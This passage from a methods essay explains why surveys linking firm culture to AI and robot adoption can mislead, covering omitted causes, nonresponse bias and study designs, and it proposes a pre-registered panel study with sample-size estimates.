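b̂ = b + g × d

Suppose that selling in a growing market raises a firm's chance of using robots by 10 percentage points, because the firm has money and orders. Growth also makes managers more willing to take risks, so 60 percent of innovation-minded firms are in growing markets, compared with 30 percent of other firms. If culture has no effect at all (b = 0), a survey that doesn't measure market growth will still show a gap of

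10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 3 percentage points

With 3,100 firms, this false effect would be statistically significant 80 percent of the time. If an omitted cause instead makes innovation-minded firms less likely to adopt, g × d is negative and may hide a real effect.

Researchers can measure more of these causes. In the British data, AI users had spent about six times as much on advertising and marketing as non-users in 2021, and four times as much on software. Coyle and colleagues found that management still predicted AI use after they controlled for this spending. They got a similar result when they matched firms with high management scores to low-scoring firms of similar size, age, industry and productivity, though matching can't account for traits that nobody recorded.

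Coyle and colleagues also point out that if better management were just a sign of a better firm, it should predict adoption of every technology, not only AI. This counts against an omitted cause that promotes all technologies equally, but not against one that promotes AI in particular. For example, a firm whose staff mostly write reports and analyse figures has more use for AI than for robots, and may also set more targets. The broad industry controls would capture only part of this.

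Measuring culture before adoption doesn't rule out a third cause, since a growing market may have influenced both the culture and the decision to adopt. Studies of what happens to firms after adoption have a similar problem. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023) reports that American adopters were already large, so differences between them and other firms may have little to do with the technology.

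### When most firms don't reply

Response rates were 69 percent in the American business survey, 27 percent in the British one, about 20 percent in Denmark and 3 percent for the official Swiss sample. How much a low rate biases the results depends on whether culture and technology together affect who replies. If the 3 percent who replied in Switzerland were a random draw, they would differ from Swiss firms as a whole only by chance.

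In this invented example, 20 percent of firms use AI, whether or not they are innovation-minded. Managers are keen to fill in the survey only if their firm is innovation-minded and uses AI, because they then have a success to describe.

| | All firms | Share that reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation-minded, uses AI | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Innovation-minded, no AI | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |
| Other culture, uses AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
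| Other culture, no AI | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

Among the firms that reply, 56 percent of the innovation-minded ones use AI, compared with 20 percent of the others, so the researcher would report a large effect of culture that doesn't exist. If having either AI or an innovative culture were enough to make managers reply, the two would instead look negatively related.

Weighting the replies by size and industry wouldn't correct this, because response rates differ between firms of the same size and industry. It would be better to telephone a small random sample of non-respondents until most have answered a few questions, then compare their answers with those of the firms that originally replied.

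Panels also lose firms. Coyle and colleagues had usable answers about technology from 7,525 firms, but their main comparison included only 1,292, partly because they deliberately excluded some firms and partly because others had incomplete data.

Researchers can also leave out the make-up of the sample when they announce results. Using the survey by Hayton and colleagues, Warwick Business School reported that nearly 80 percent of "UK firms" were using AI, robotics or automation, but more than a third of the firms in that sample had at least 500 employees.

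### Which designs rule out what

The table runs from the weakest design to the strongest, assuming that researchers carry out each one equally well.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single survey | Differences that the researcher measured accurately and held constant | Reverse causation, common-source bias and unmeasured causes |
| Culture measured before adoption | Reverse causation, if the firms had not yet adopted | Unmeasured causes |
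| Panel that repeats both measures | Unmeasured causes that stay constant, such as a founder's upbringing | Causes that change, such as a new chief executive |
| Outside shock to culture | Most unmeasured causes, if the shock affects adoption only through culture | Other effects of the shock |
| Experiment | All other causes, apart from chance | Whether the result holds outside the experiment |

A panel may estimate the effect of culture less accurately than the design above it. It compares each firm with its own past, so it uses only changes in the firm's culture score, and small changes are mostly measurement error. If each score has a reliability of 0.5 and firms' true cultures correlate at 0.8 between two dates, only a sixth of the variation in the recorded changes is real, so the estimated effect would be a sixth of the true one.

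It is hard to find an outside event that changes only a firm's culture. Germany's minimum wage raised pay at some plants for reasons unrelated to their plans for robots, but no law suddenly makes a firm more hierarchical. Wiese and colleagues consider it unrealistic to find a suitable outside influence for each of the four culture types. A founder's sudden death might change a firm's culture, but it would also change the firm's strategy, its finances and who approves its purchases.

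Researchers can't assign a culture to a firm for ten years, but they could use an experiment to test the reasoning behind the predictions. They could give managers a proposal to buy a robot and randomly vary whether the stated benefit is more consistent output or easier switching between products. If managers in control-minded firms preferred the consistent robot more strongly than other managers did, this would support the argument that control-minded people value automation for its predictability, but it wouldn't show that their firms buy more robots.

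### A better test that researchers could afford

The most practical improvement would be to add culture questions to an existing government panel survey and follow firms that don't yet have the technology. Surveying four people per firm, including some who aren't managers, would raise the reliability of the culture score from 0.5 to 0.8 if their errors were independent. Someone other than these respondents should report whether the firm has adopted the technology, or researchers could use purchase records. Researchers should also analyse the full culture scores rather than split them into groups.

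Manufacturers are the obvious group to study for robot adoption. According to Deng and colleagues, the share of German manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.2 to 8.2 percent between 2014 and 2018. If 4 percent of control-minded plants without robots and 2 percent of flexible ones adopt them over four years, or about 3 percent overall, a study would need roughly 2,300 such plants, split evenly between the two cultures, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Noise in the culture scores would raise that number, and using the full scores instead of two groups would lower it somewhat.

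AI adoption is harder to study because so many firms already use AI. Researchers could instead measure culture now and track which firms later take a step that most haven't yet taken, such as letting AI complete a customer's order without a person checking it.

The survey should ask about chatbots, other AI and industrial robots separately, since using a drone or a route planner is weak evidence that a firm values control. It should also ask whether the firm bought each technology to do work that employees had been doing, and whether jobs were lost as a result. Henseke, Davies and colleagues take this approach with British workers in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, treating workforce reductions as a separate question from technology use.

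Finally, researchers should register their predictions publicly before they see the data. With four culture types and several technologies, they could easily find a significant pairing afterwards and build a theory around it. The plan could name one main comparison, robot adoption in control-oriented and flexible firms, and treat rational and hierarchical cultures separately only as a second step. It should also state what result would count against the prediction. With 2,300 plants, an estimated gap of zero would have a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 percentage points either way, narrow enough to rule out the doubling.
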